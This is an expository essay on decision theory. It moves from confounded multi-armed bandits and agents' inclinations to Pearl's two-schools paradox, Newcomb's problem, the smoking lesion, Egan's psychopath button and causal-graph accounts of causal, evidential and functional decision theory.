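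The middle row matters most for the dispute between the two criteria. Adding the inclination as an ordinary context accounts for 93% of the improvement from the worst method to the best in the greedy casino, and 89% with the other machines. An evidentialist can accept this step, because the program is only conditioning on one more fact.

The remaining improvement of about ten wins is harder to interpret because the causal program had two other advantages. It started with results from gamblers on the casino floor, who follow their inclinations, so the results show how often a player wins by doing so. That gave it two of the four win rates it needed, while the program with context had to learn all four. It also had an extra rule that favoured whichever machine was currently ahead. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of these advantages from the benefit of counterfactual reasoning. Luck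 changes a single run's total by about 15 wins in either direction, so a difference of ten is visible only over many runs.

### Is an inclination just another piece of evidence?

NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, published the reviews, and two reviewers made much the same point. One wrote that if a program can measure the player's intention, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, and asked why the program with context hadn't received the casino-floor data. Another suggested replacing the two machines with an "intuition arm" and a "counter-intuition arm". In the greedy casino these pay 0.15 and 0.45, and ordinary Thompson sampling would soon find the better one.

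The authors conceded most of this. They agreed that a program for contextual bandits can solve the problem, and described their agent as maximising reward "conditioned on that intention as evidence". They claimed credit for distinguishing the intended action from the executed one, and for showing how a program could use easily collected observational data. They also noted that with two actions an agent doesn't need a record of anyone's intentions, because it can work out the 0.45 from the two averages.

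The paper warns that not every variable is a legitimate context, and that telling which ones are requires understanding how the data came about. The blood test in the medical examples is not a legitimate context, but adjusting for it misled only because diet influenced who got the treatment. When a program chooses its actions using only the variables it conditions on, nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. Conditioning on an irrelevant fact from before the action may then slow the program's learning but won't mislead it.

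*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) makes a similar argument about programs that learn from the results of their own actions. It concludes that these programs' conditional probabilities correctly reflect causal effects, because no unobserved confounder influences both their decisions and the rewards. The greedy casino is consistent with this. A program that ignores inclination will learn the true causal effect of playing each machine, which is a 30% chance of winning, but it loses money because it doesn't use inclination to choose a machine.

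The program needs causal assumptions again when it uses other people's results. A gambler who relies on other players' win rates must assume that those players followed their inclinations, that their inclinations arose in the same way as hers, and that following an inclination deliberately pays as well as following it without thinking. One reviewer pointed out that all the players would have to form their intentions in the same way. The authors' reply that their approach needs "no modeling assumptions whatsoever" is therefore too strong.

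An intention also differs in practice from an ordinary context. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee point out that a context such as the weather is present however the agent chooses, whereas an experiment that assigns actions at random bypasses the agent's intention. If the inspectors had asked each gambler which machine she was about to play before sending her to one, their own results would have shown the 0.45 directly.

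### More machines and better records

With more than two options, the observational and experimental averages no longer identify the best action. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) describes a casino with four machines, where drunkenness and the lights again determine which machine each gambler is inclined to play. If the machines stand in a circle, a gambler wins 20% of the time on the one she is drawn to, 60% on the next, 50% on the one after that and 30% on the last. Whichever machine they play, customers win 20% of the time and players in a randomised trial win 40%.

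A gambler who knows only these averages can work out that moving to another machine at random would win about 47% of the time, but not that moving to the next machine in the circle would win 60%. To learn this, she can note her inclination each time, then pick a machine at random and record the result. This amounts to a separate randomised trial for each inclination. Forney and his co-authors prove that the method can estimate E(Y_a | X = x) for any number of actions.

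Learning the win rate for each combination of machine and inclination takes longer as the number of machines grows, since four machines and four inclinations already give sixteen rates. Older data can help. Records from the casino floor supply the four rates for people who follow their inclinations. A randomised trial gives each machine's average over all inclinations, so once a program has estimated three of a machine's rates, it can calculate the fourth. In simulations of 3,000 plays, a program that combined all these sources had an average regret of 42.23, compared with 65.04 for one that used the floor records but not the trial. In another simulated casino, where the machine with the best trial average was the best choice for only one of the four inclinations, average regret was 36.91 with the trial data and 64.70 without it.

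Sometimes the best choice is not to interfere, as with Vassend's thermostat. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) gives a model in which leaving a variable alone always yields the reward, while forcing it to either value yields it only half the time.

Using a person's inclinations outside a simulation requires detecting them before the person acts. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) describes a driver, Doc, and a computer in the steering wheel, Rob, that senses which way Doc is about to turn and can overrule him. Rob can learn when to overrule Doc only if it senses his choice accurately and the road conditions don't change before it acts. Park and Lee point out more generally that a counterfactual action can be mathematically well defined even when no available experiment could carry it out.

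In medical statistics, a person's "natural treatment value" is the treatment they would take if nobody assigned one. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) points out that this is hard to record over time, because once an algorithm makes the decisions, people have little reason to say what they would have chosen, or even to think about it. The article proposes letting people choose their own treatment until a suitable moment, then handing the decisions to the algorithm. Until then, their preferences can be observed from what they do.

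### Pearl's two schools

An agent can also change her inclination by thinking about it. In *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret*, Pearl (2010) imagines a study of two schools, A and B. The study randomly assigned 100 students to each school, and half of them passed the state exam. Another 200 students chose their own school, 100 choosing each, and all failed. One possible explanation is that A neglects mathematics, B neglects history, the exam requires both, and students choose the school that suits their strengths.

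A student named Joe has just chosen A. If he is typical of the students in the study, he will fail. To find out how he would do at B, he can use the same equation as the gambler. Half of the students assigned to B would have chosen it anyway, and they were bound to fail. Since half of all those assigned to B passed, everyone who would have chosen A must have passed there:

0.5 = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1

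Joe should apparently switch to B. But once he intends to choose B, the same reasoning favors A, because the students who chose B would all have passed at A. Whichever school he chooses, he will wish he had chosen the other, so tossing a coin seems better than deciding himself.

Pearl's answer relies on exchangeability. The students in the study made their choices without seeing its results. If Joe dismisses the results because he thinks he is special, he is like those students and will fail, but he won't be torn between the schools. If he accepts the results and is torn, he is no longer exchangeable with them, so their results may not apply to him. Pearl concludes that Joe should switch once, but says we don't know whether he should switch again after realising how futile his choices seem.

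If accepting the results makes Joe different from the students in the study, it isn't obvious why he can rely on those results even for the first switch. He still needs a weaker form of exchangeability, in which his original preference arose in the same way as theirs and the schools affect him as they affected the other students. Pearl's suggested explanation meets both conditions. Joe was drawn to A because he is strong in history, and reading a study doesn't change that. At B he will learn the mathematics he needs. The students who chose B failed because they were strong in mathematics and never learned enough history, a problem Joe doesn't have. On this explanation he should switch once and stay at B, which is a firmer answer than Pearl gives.

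The same distinction matters for the gambler. Forney and his co-authors define an intent as the choice that the agent's circumstances, including the hidden factors, produce without outside intervention. In their simulations, a fixed equation generates the intent, so nothing the program learns can change it. But a person who has learned to reverse her inclinations might start to feel drawn to the better machine immediately. If she reversed that feeling too, she would again win 15% of the time.

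Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee consider agents who change their minds several times while deliberating, and hold that "only the final choice matters". This is correct for interpreting records of people who acted on their final choices. But a gambler who has studied those records should start from the choice she would have made without them, which may be hard for her to know.

The case for Joe switching once also depends on why the other students failed, which the study doesn't show. Suppose instead that the examiners can foresee which school each student will finally choose, after any second thoughts, and test only the subject that this school neglects. They can't foresee a coin toss, so half of the students assigned by chance still pass. The pass rates are the same as before, and each student who chose a school would still have passed at the other one. But if Joe switches to B, the examiners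 will have foreseen it and he will fail there. Neither school is a ratifiable choice, because deciding on either makes the other look better. Joe would have an even chance of passing if he tossed a coin that he was sure to obey, but no chance if he made a decision the examiners could foresee.

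## What are the arguments for each criterion in Newcomb's problem?

Unlike the gambler, a Newcomb player may know nothing about herself that would make the two criteria agree. She then has to decide which comparison to trust.

### The dominance argument

The main argument for two-boxing has four premises:

1. The opaque box already holds either $1,000,000 or nothing.
2. The player's choice has no influence on which it holds.
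3. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one if the million is there, and $1,000 more if it isn't.
4. If one option is better than another in every possible state, and the choice between them has no influence on which state holds, a rational agent takes the better option.

It follows that the player should take both boxes. The story guarantees the first three premises, so an evidentialist has to reject the fourth.

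Both camps agree that dominance needs some restriction. Without one, it would support the conclusion of the student in the first section that studying was wasted effort. Causalists apply the rule only to states that the choice doesn't influence. Evidentialists apply it only to states that the choice gives no evidence about, so they don't apply it to the contents of the opaque box. Studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one, so both restrictions rule out the student's reasoning, and the example doesn't show which restriction is right.

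In his 1969 article, Nozick also imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whatever the friend sees, she will hope that the player takes both boxes. An evidential player knows this and still takes only the opaque box. Such a player is like the doctor who would treat a patient only if she didn't know the patient's sex.

Evidentialists can point out that the doctor's decision is no evidence of her patient's sex, whereas the player's decision is evidence of what the box contains. The friend also knows what is in the box, which the player doesn't. If she told the player, the evidential criterion would recommend taking both boxes too.

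### The track record

The main argument for one-boxing starts from a claim about data. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and that the predictor is right about 90% of each group:

| | One-boxers | Average payoff | Two-boxers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box full | 900 | $1,000,000 | 100 | $1,001,000 |
| Box empty | 100 | $0 | 900 | $1,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | $900,000 | 1,000 | $101,000 |

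One-boxers leave with about nine times as much money as two-boxers, on average. Anyone can predict this before playing, so a person who takes both boxes chooses an option she expects to do worse. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which Ahmed and Price (2012) describe in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* as the best-known argument for EDT.

Causalists reply that the comparison is confounded, because the predictor fills the box for the kind of person who takes only that box. Two-boxers did better than one-boxers whether the box was full or empty. In Gallow (2021), *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth a person creates in the long run, rather than how much she ends up with. By that measure, each two-boxer in the table gained $1,000 that a one-boxer would have left behind.

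Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), argues that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The predictor had already left it out of their boxes before they chose, so "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He did not expect this to convince one-boxers. For that, he would have needed a case in which people who follow the evidential criterion can likewise expect to end up poorer for it.

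Lewis imagined a predictor that puts the million in the box only when it predicts the choice that is irrational by the evidential criterion. But no predictor can do this reliably if the player knows its policy. If the irrational choice were one-boxing, then one-boxing would be strong evidence of a million, and so would be rational by that criterion. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, since each side can consistently reject the other's account of what the winnings show about rationality.

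Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) point out in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* that two-boxers can also ask one-boxers why they aren't even richer. They quote Joyce, who complains that a one-boxer changes the subject when she is asked why she left the $1,000 and answers "why aren't you rich?"

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, answers the charge of confounding. He argues that the causalist sorts players by what was in the box, which a player doesn't know. If a player sorts them only by what she knows about herself, such as her age or mood, one-boxers still do better in every group. He concludes that she has no reason to think the bottom row of the table doesn't apply to her.

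This is a good reason for the player to expect more money if she takes one box. A causalist can accept that expectation and still deny that it is a reason to take one box. The same argument implies that a smoker who can't tell whether she has the lesion should abstain, because she also knows nothing that would screen off smoking from cancer.

### Why do many one-boxers smoke?

Many people who would take one box would still smoke in the smoking lesion problem. One explanation is that the correlation in Newcomb's problem arises through the player's own deliberation. The predictor forecasts her reasoning, so it has probably foreseen whatever she concludes. The lesion instead gives a person a taste for cigarettes, which she can notice before she starts to reason.

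Two altered cases can test this explanation. First, suppose the predictor ignores people's reasoning and fills the box for carriers of a gene that 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers have. The payoffs and conditional probabilities stay the same, but the problem now feels more like the smoking lesion and two-boxing seems more natural, which supports the explanation.

Now suppose the lesion causes no craving but makes people find arguments for smoking convincing. A woman who reasons her way to smoking then gets evidence about whether she has the lesion that she couldn't have got from any earlier feeling. Abstaining still doesn't seem to do her any good, though it should seem as sensible as one-boxing if all that mattered were whether the correlation runs through deliberation.

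The important difference seems to be that the predictor responds to the player's reasoning, whereas the lesion only shapes the smoker's. Functional decision theory builds on this difference. Isaacs and Levinstein describe it as CDT with two changes: the agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure had a different output, and she counts effects that aren't causal in the ordinary sense. A different output would have led an accurate predictor to a different forecast, but it wouldn't have removed a lesion. There is a further dispute about whether the causal graph should have an arrow from her reasoning to the forecast.

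Another difference is that a player could have prepared for Newcomb's problem, whereas no resolution would have protected her from a lesion. Before the predictor scanned her brain, even a causal agent would have wanted to become a one-boxer, because this would have caused the predictor to fill the box. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to bind herself to at the start of her life, so it recommends one-boxing. Causalists reply that the player is choosing after the scan, when it is too late to influence the forecast.

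Neither difference appears in the evidential formula, which gives the same answer whenever the conditional probabilities and payoffs are the same. So people who one-box and smoke may agree with EDT that they should take one box without accepting its reasons.

### Paying for better news

Lewis objected that EDT recommends acting to get good news about "matters which you have no control over", and compared its followers to ostriches. Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem can't establish this charge, and offer a case in which the agent gains nothing except good news.

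In their case, a gang has abducted John and tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. John first goes through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that the light is red in any later round. The gang then erases his memory of the round. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

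Imagine 1,000 prisoners in John's position, of whom the gang will free 500 and torture 500. Counting each red light that one of them sees gives these figures:

| | Red lights seen by prisoners later freed | Red lights seen by prisoners later tortured | Share seen by the tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 145 | 945 | 86.7% |

Paying produces 90 extra red lights, half of them seen by prisoners who will go free. John's probability of torture is therefore about 3.3 percentage points lower given that he pays. If escaping torture is worth $1,000,000 to him, paying looks about $33,000 better by the evidential criterion. But the gang tortures 500 prisoners in either case. Paying now is only evidence that John pays in both rounds, in which case the light he sees may be rigged and give no information about the coin.

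The track-record argument counts against EDT here, because prisoners who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't, and they also lose money. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT either, because the correlation depends on what John actually does in the two rounds, and noticing an urge to pay wouldn't remove it.

The case depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round it is. On one view, he learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then 84% whether or not he pays, so he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin, which determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round. John then never sees two lights that look the same, and Isaacs and Levinstein argue that all the main views give probabilities of 90% and 86.7%.

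They accept that a ratifiability test would plausibly change the result, but doubt the test because it sometimes rules out every option. An evidentialist could also choose a policy before the first light flashes. At that point the probability of torture is 50% under either policy, so she would decide not to pay. But this departs from ordinary EDT, which uses what the agent knows when she acts. The case is harder for ordinary EDT than Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers can at least argue that they end up with more money.

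### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases in which following CDT appears to mean ignoring an obvious warning. In one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

Let pressing be worth 10 to Paul if he survives and −100 if he dies, let not pressing be worth 0, and let p be his probability of being a psychopath. Pressing the button doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so its causal value is:

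10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110 × p

If Paul's probability of being a psychopath is 0.05, pressing the button has a causal expected value of 4.5, and CDT seems to recommend it. But if 90% of people who press such buttons are psychopaths, the evidential value of pressing is −89. Egan thinks Paul clearly shouldn't press.

Joyce replied in 2012 that Paul hasn't finished deliberating. If he starts to lean toward pressing, he gains evidence about himself, and a causal agent should use all her evidence. Suppose only 1% of people who refrain are psychopaths. If Paul comes to think it 20% likely that he will press, p rises to about 19% and the causal value of pressing falls to about −11. He should then lean back toward refraining. His beliefs settle when he thinks it about 9% likely that he will press. At that point p is also about 9%, and the two options are equally good.

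CDT therefore doesn't imply that Paul should press on the basis of his initial 5%. But it doesn't imply that pressing is wrong either, since neither option is better once his beliefs have settled. Anyone who shares Egan's judgement will still think that CDT is missing something. In *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood finds Egan's cases compelling and proposes a different theory that stays as close to CDT as possible.

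Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against CDT. But deliberation affects the options differently in the two problems. As a Newcomb player becomes more confident that she will take both boxes, she expects less money from either option, but still $1,000 more from two-boxing. For Paul, in Egan's example, becoming more confident about his choice changes which option is better.

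### A bet on the past

Ahmed's objection to CDT does not involve this instability. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet, but that the past and the laws of nature determine which one she will take.

| | P is true | P is false |
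|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, then P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, then P is false and she loses $1. But nothing she does now can influence the past, so a causal agent gives P the same probability, p, under both options:

Bet 1: 10 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 11 × p − 1

Bet 2: 1 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11 × p − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever the value of p, so CDT recommends a bet that Suzie is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win.

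A causalist can defend Bet 1 in the same way as two-boxing. After losing her dollar, Suzie could say that Bet 2 would have cost her $10, because the past was not one that would make her take it. Philosophers who follow Lewis make sense of this by imagining a world with the same past in which a tiny breach of the laws just before the choice leads Suzie to take Bet 2.

The defence is less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem. When the predictor is fallible, a few two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. If the past determines people's choices, nobody can win the $10 on Bet 1, yet under CDT that prize counts in the bet's favour. Kment's mixed view avoids the problem, because on that view Suzie should use EDT. A causalist could instead deny that Suzie has a real decision to make, but CDT would then have no advice for anyone who shares her beliefs.

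### A bet on the laws

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, extends the problem to people who are merely confident in a deterministic theory. He asks whether someone who cares only about speaking the truth must say the theory is true, and whether someone in a Newcomb-style problem must take two boxes. Causalists are under pressure to answer yes to both, but Elga proves that a wide range of decision theories can't support both answers.

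*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco, 2023) presents the proof as two problems in which a player either raises her hand or keeps it down. She is 99% sure of the theory, D. H is the claim that the world was once in a state that, if D is true, implies that she raises her hand. If D is true and H is false, she keeps it down.

In the first problem, she wins $100 if she raises her hand and D is true, or if she keeps it down and D is false. In the second, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

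To take the extra $1,000 on causal grounds, she has to hold the past fixed, so that H has the same probability, h, whichever option she considers. But this affects the first problem:

- If she raises her hand, she wins only if D is true, which requires H. Her chance of winning is at most h.
- If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false and she wins. Her chance of winning is at least h.

Betting on a theory she is 99% sure of is therefore no better than betting against it. If she instead holds her confidence in the theory fixed at 99%, H has a probability of at least 0.99 if she raises her hand and at most 0.01 if she keeps it down. In the second problem, raising her hand is then worth at least $990,000 and keeping it down at most $11,000, so she raises it and gives up the extra $1,000, which amounts to one-boxing.

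Fusco replies that a player can start both problems with the same beliefs but finish them with different ones. In her example, a woman can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus, and accurate predictors have forecast where she will go. Out of habit, she is 75% sure that they forecast Hoboken. In one problem, there is $10 in Hoboken if they forecast Hoboken, or $15 in Secaucus if they forecast Secaucus. Staying is then worth $7.50 on average, and going is worth $3.75. In the other problem, she has already received $20 if they forecast Hoboken, and she gets $5 for going to Secaucus whatever they forecast. Going is then worth $20 on average, and staying is worth $15.

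She therefore stays in the first case and goes in the second. As she acts, she becomes more confident in the forecast that matches her action, so she finishes the two problems with opposite beliefs. Fusco concludes that Elga's proof doesn't rule out one person betting on the theory and also taking two boxes, because the proof applies to a single set of probabilities.

But the example doesn't quite match Elga's problems. The limits on her chance of winning apply for every value of h, including the one she reaches when she finishes deliberating. However sure she becomes that she will raise her hand, keeping it down remains at least as good a bet, provided she holds the past fixed. To prefer betting on the theory, she apparently has to hold the theory fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second, and Fusco doesn't explain why she may switch. Changing her beliefs doesn't help Suzie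 either, because Bet 1 is $9 better whatever she believes about P.

In a 2016 reply that Fusco also discusses, Joyce argues that if the theory is true, one of the player's options is impossible and she has no real decision to make, so she should consider only what happens if it is false. Keeping her hand down is then better in both problems. This makes CDT's advice consistent, but only by having her bet against a theory she is almost sure is true. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* instead suggests letting impossible worlds count when an agent considers what would happen if she acted differently.

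### How philosophers divide

In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 39% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two-boxing, and 31% one-boxing. The others said, for example, that they were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough. Specialists in decision theory favour two-boxing by a wider margin.

The survey percentages don't show how many philosophers accept each criterion, because respondents gave only their choice, and people can make the same choice for different reasons. A one-boxer might follow functional decision theory, and a two-boxer might be an evidentialist who accepts Eells's defence.

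Specialists favour two-boxing by a wider margin, but that doesn't show that the arguments for it are better either. Studying decision theory may persuade people to take both boxes, but people who already find causal reasoning natural may also be more likely to specialise in it. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The split does weaken any argument that relies on one answer to Newcomb's problem being obvious. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think the problem can't test the two theories, because each side has good reasons by its own standards and none by the other's. In their view, a player who misses out on money may look absurd without being irrational. This is plausible for Newcomb's problem, where there is a case for each choice, but it is harder to apply to John, who pays to change the evidence without making any prisoner safer.

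## Which causal graph describes Newcomb's problem?

The dominance argument relies on the premise that the player's choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box. On a causal graph, this means there is no arrow from the choice to the box's contents. The agent has to decide which arrows to leave out before using the causal criterion to choose an action.

Records of past games can't determine which causal graph describes Newcomb's problem. Suppose that 410 of 500 one-boxers found the million, and 90 of 500 two-boxers did. These counts fit both a graph with an arrow from the choice to the prediction and a graph with the arrow reversed. If the choice influences the prediction, P(full | do(one box)) equals the observed 0.82, and a causal agent should take one box. If the prediction influences the choice, setting the choice removes the arrow, so the box is full with probability 0.5 under either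 option and the agent should take both boxes.

A causal arrow between the choice and the prediction is not believable in either direction. The choice comes after the prediction, and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) that changing the prediction would not change the choice. The correlation between the two must come from something else.

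### The standard graph

The usual graph includes the player's state before the game, such as a disposition to take one box or both. Arrows run from this state to both the choice and the prediction. The prediction determines what the opaque box contains, and the contents and the choice determine the payoff.

The counts above could arise if half of the players are disposed to take one box and half to take both, each player acts on her disposition with probability 0.9, and the predictor identifies that disposition with probability 0.9.

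| | One-boxers | of whom found the million | Two-boxers | of whom found the million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposed to take one box (500) | 450 | 405 | 50 | 45 |
| Disposed to take both (500) | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| Everyone | 500 | 410 | 500 | 90 |

Setting the choice erases the arrow from disposition to choice. The two dispositions then keep their equal weights whichever option the player considers:

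P(full | do(one box)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

P(full | do(both boxes)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

One-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so she should take both boxes. If she conditioned on her choice instead, one-boxing would be worth $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000.

But if she could set her disposition, a disposition to take one box would be worth $900,100, because the box would be full with probability 0.9 and she would still take the extra $1,000 with probability 0.1. A disposition to take both would be worth $100,900. The causal criterion and the graph are the same as when she sets her action, and only the variable she sets is different.

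Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat the choice of graph as a general problem for CDT. They call CDT underspecified because it needs a graph with a single node for the agent's action, whereas a real action arises from many neurons or transistors. Treating the action as a single node may also hide some of its consequences. For example, a computer might overheat if it chose an action that took a lot of computation, and a graph that leaves out the transistors may not show this.

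### Setting the decision instead of the action

Wolfgang Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box, although he had been a two-boxer since 1976. He distinguishes an action from the decision that causes it. For Spohn, a decision is a state of mind that includes the agent's beliefs, desires and resulting intention. He calls a graph with a node for the decision "reflexive".

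Spohn develops the idea with a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you get the money even if you never drink. If you decide only at noon, the scan is already done and you have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't honestly form the intention. But if you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Spohn thinks you should decide to drink, and then do it at noon without reconsidering.

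Newcomb's problem can have a similar graph. In Eells's metatickle defence, which favours two-boxing, an unknown common cause influences both the prediction and the player's decision. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause of the prediction and the player's action. If the predictor detects the decision with 90% accuracy and the player does what she has decided, her expected payoff is $900,000 if she decides on one box and $101,000 if she decides on both.

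Every arrow in Spohn's graph runs from an earlier event to a later one. If we remove the decision from the graph but keep the correlation it produced, an arrow seems to run from the choice back to the prediction. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow" because it only stands in for the missing common cause.

Spohn's approach doesn't tell people to abstain in the smoking lesion problem. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer, getting rid of the desire wouldn't change the gene. Spohn would advise against smoking only if smoking itself caused cancer, or if the desire to smoke caused it by some other route.

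Jeffrey's ratifiability test also distinguishes decisions from actions, but it compares the actions that might follow a given decision, whereas Spohn compares the decisions themselves. Spohn also counts a person as decided only if she refuses to reconsider, so she can't plan to decide on one box and then take both.

An obvious objection is that the toxin puzzle explicitly requires an early decision, whereas a Newcomb player may first hear about the game when the boxes are already in front of her. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and only discovers this by deliberating. He compares this with your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anyone asked. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

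In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. Suppose a player arrives committed to one box and starts to have doubts. The box is full with probability 0.9, so she expects $900,000 if she keeps to her commitment and $901,000 if she abandons it. The graph needs a new node for her doubts, which comes after the prediction and influences only her choice. A causal agent who sets this node will take both boxes.

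Spohn's argument works well for someone choosing a commitment before the predictor examines her, but an ordinary causal agent would also want to be a one-boxer at that stage. To justify one-boxing after the prediction, Spohn has to say that the player has nothing left to decide. The advice to take one box would then come too late for anyone who discovers that she was committed to two. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal graph.

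### Two games or one?

The physicist Gregory Benford worked with Newcomb and often discussed the paradox with him. Newcomb said he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games, and that the story doesn't specify which one.

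Let y be the player's choice and g the prediction. There are two ways to split their joint distribution:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

The player Wolpert and Benford call Fearful uses the top line. She sets P(y), the probability of each choice, and the predictor sets P(g | y), its accuracy. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she does best by one-boxing with certainty, which gives her an expected $900,000.

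A player called Realist factors the joint probability of her choice and the prediction as P(y | g)P(g). She sets P(y | g), the probability of each choice given the prediction, and the predictor sets P(g), the probability of each prediction. She can't see the prediction, so P(y | g) must be the same for every prediction. Since she can't affect P(g), she does best by taking both boxes.

The two players can't both be right about what they control. Suppose a player takes both boxes with probability 0.75 and the predictor is 90% accurate about each choice. The predictor then predicts two-boxing with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The player takes both boxes 96% of the time when it predicts two-boxing, but only 25% of the time when it predicts one-boxing. With this predictor, Realist can't make both figures 75%, as she thought she could, because a predictor that was right about 90%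 of two-boxers would then also predict two-boxing for 90% of one-boxers, and so be right about only 10% of them.

Almost any level of accuracy produces this conflict, so Wolpert and Benford consider the predictor's accuracy a distraction. They conclude that the principles of dominance and expected utility don't conflict, because each applies to a different game.

Another version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), states Realist's assumption as P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g), which means the choice and the prediction are independent. Neal objects that this discards the defining feature of the problem, the predictor's skill. He points out that the prediction can depend probabilistically on the choice without depending on it causally.

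The objection is sound, because a two-boxer who uses the standard graph doesn't have to deny that the predictor is skilled. She accepts that 82% of one-boxers and 18% of two-boxers find the million, and uses a probability of 0.5 for both options only when calculating what her choice would cause. Both sets of figures can describe the same situation, as with observing and setting the barometer. Fearful uses the standard graph's observational distribution, and Realist uses its interventional distribution.

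Wolpert and Benford wanted to resolve the paradox using probability alone, without controversial ideas such as causality. They therefore say that nothing would change if the algorithm made its "prediction" after the choice. Causalists agree that timing doesn't matter in itself, but they would ask whether the choice caused the later prediction. If it did, they would take one box, and the probabilities of y and g alone don't show whether it did.

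### Setting the output of the procedure

The timing objection to Spohn applies to a mental state that the player has before the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein describe a proposal that avoids this objection by setting the output of the agent's decision procedure wherever anyone runs that procedure. They credit the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and, independently, to Spohn.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical computer programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. On the causal criterion, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so each program defects and gets 1. But identical deterministic programs can't make different choices, so it is impossible for one to get 3 and the other 0.

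In the proposed graph, a node for the procedure's output has an arrow to each program's action. Setting the output to "cooperate" makes both programs cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1. If Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction by working through the player's own procedure, a similar node has arrows to both the prediction and the player's choice. Setting that node to "one box" fills the opaque box. Reconsidering at the last minute makes no difference, because an accurate predictor will have worked through that too.

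A blackmail case from the same paper shows that the proposal is not equivalent to EDT. An investment program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming and predicts perfectly how the program would respond to a demand for $100 million. He sends the demand, with an explanation of his policy, only if either there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

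Once the program has received the demand, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying and losing $100 million rather than $150 million. But a procedure that pays loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Neither the procedure nor the payment influences the scandal, so setting the procedure's output favours refusing, as does CDT.

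This kind of intervention is hard to define. For an ordinary intervention, we can imagine somebody pushing a needle or handing over a pill. But the output of a deterministic procedure on a given input is a mathematical fact, and it isn't clear what else would have to change if that fact were different. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own procedure in a program written in another language, and what should happen to programs that only roughly resemble it.

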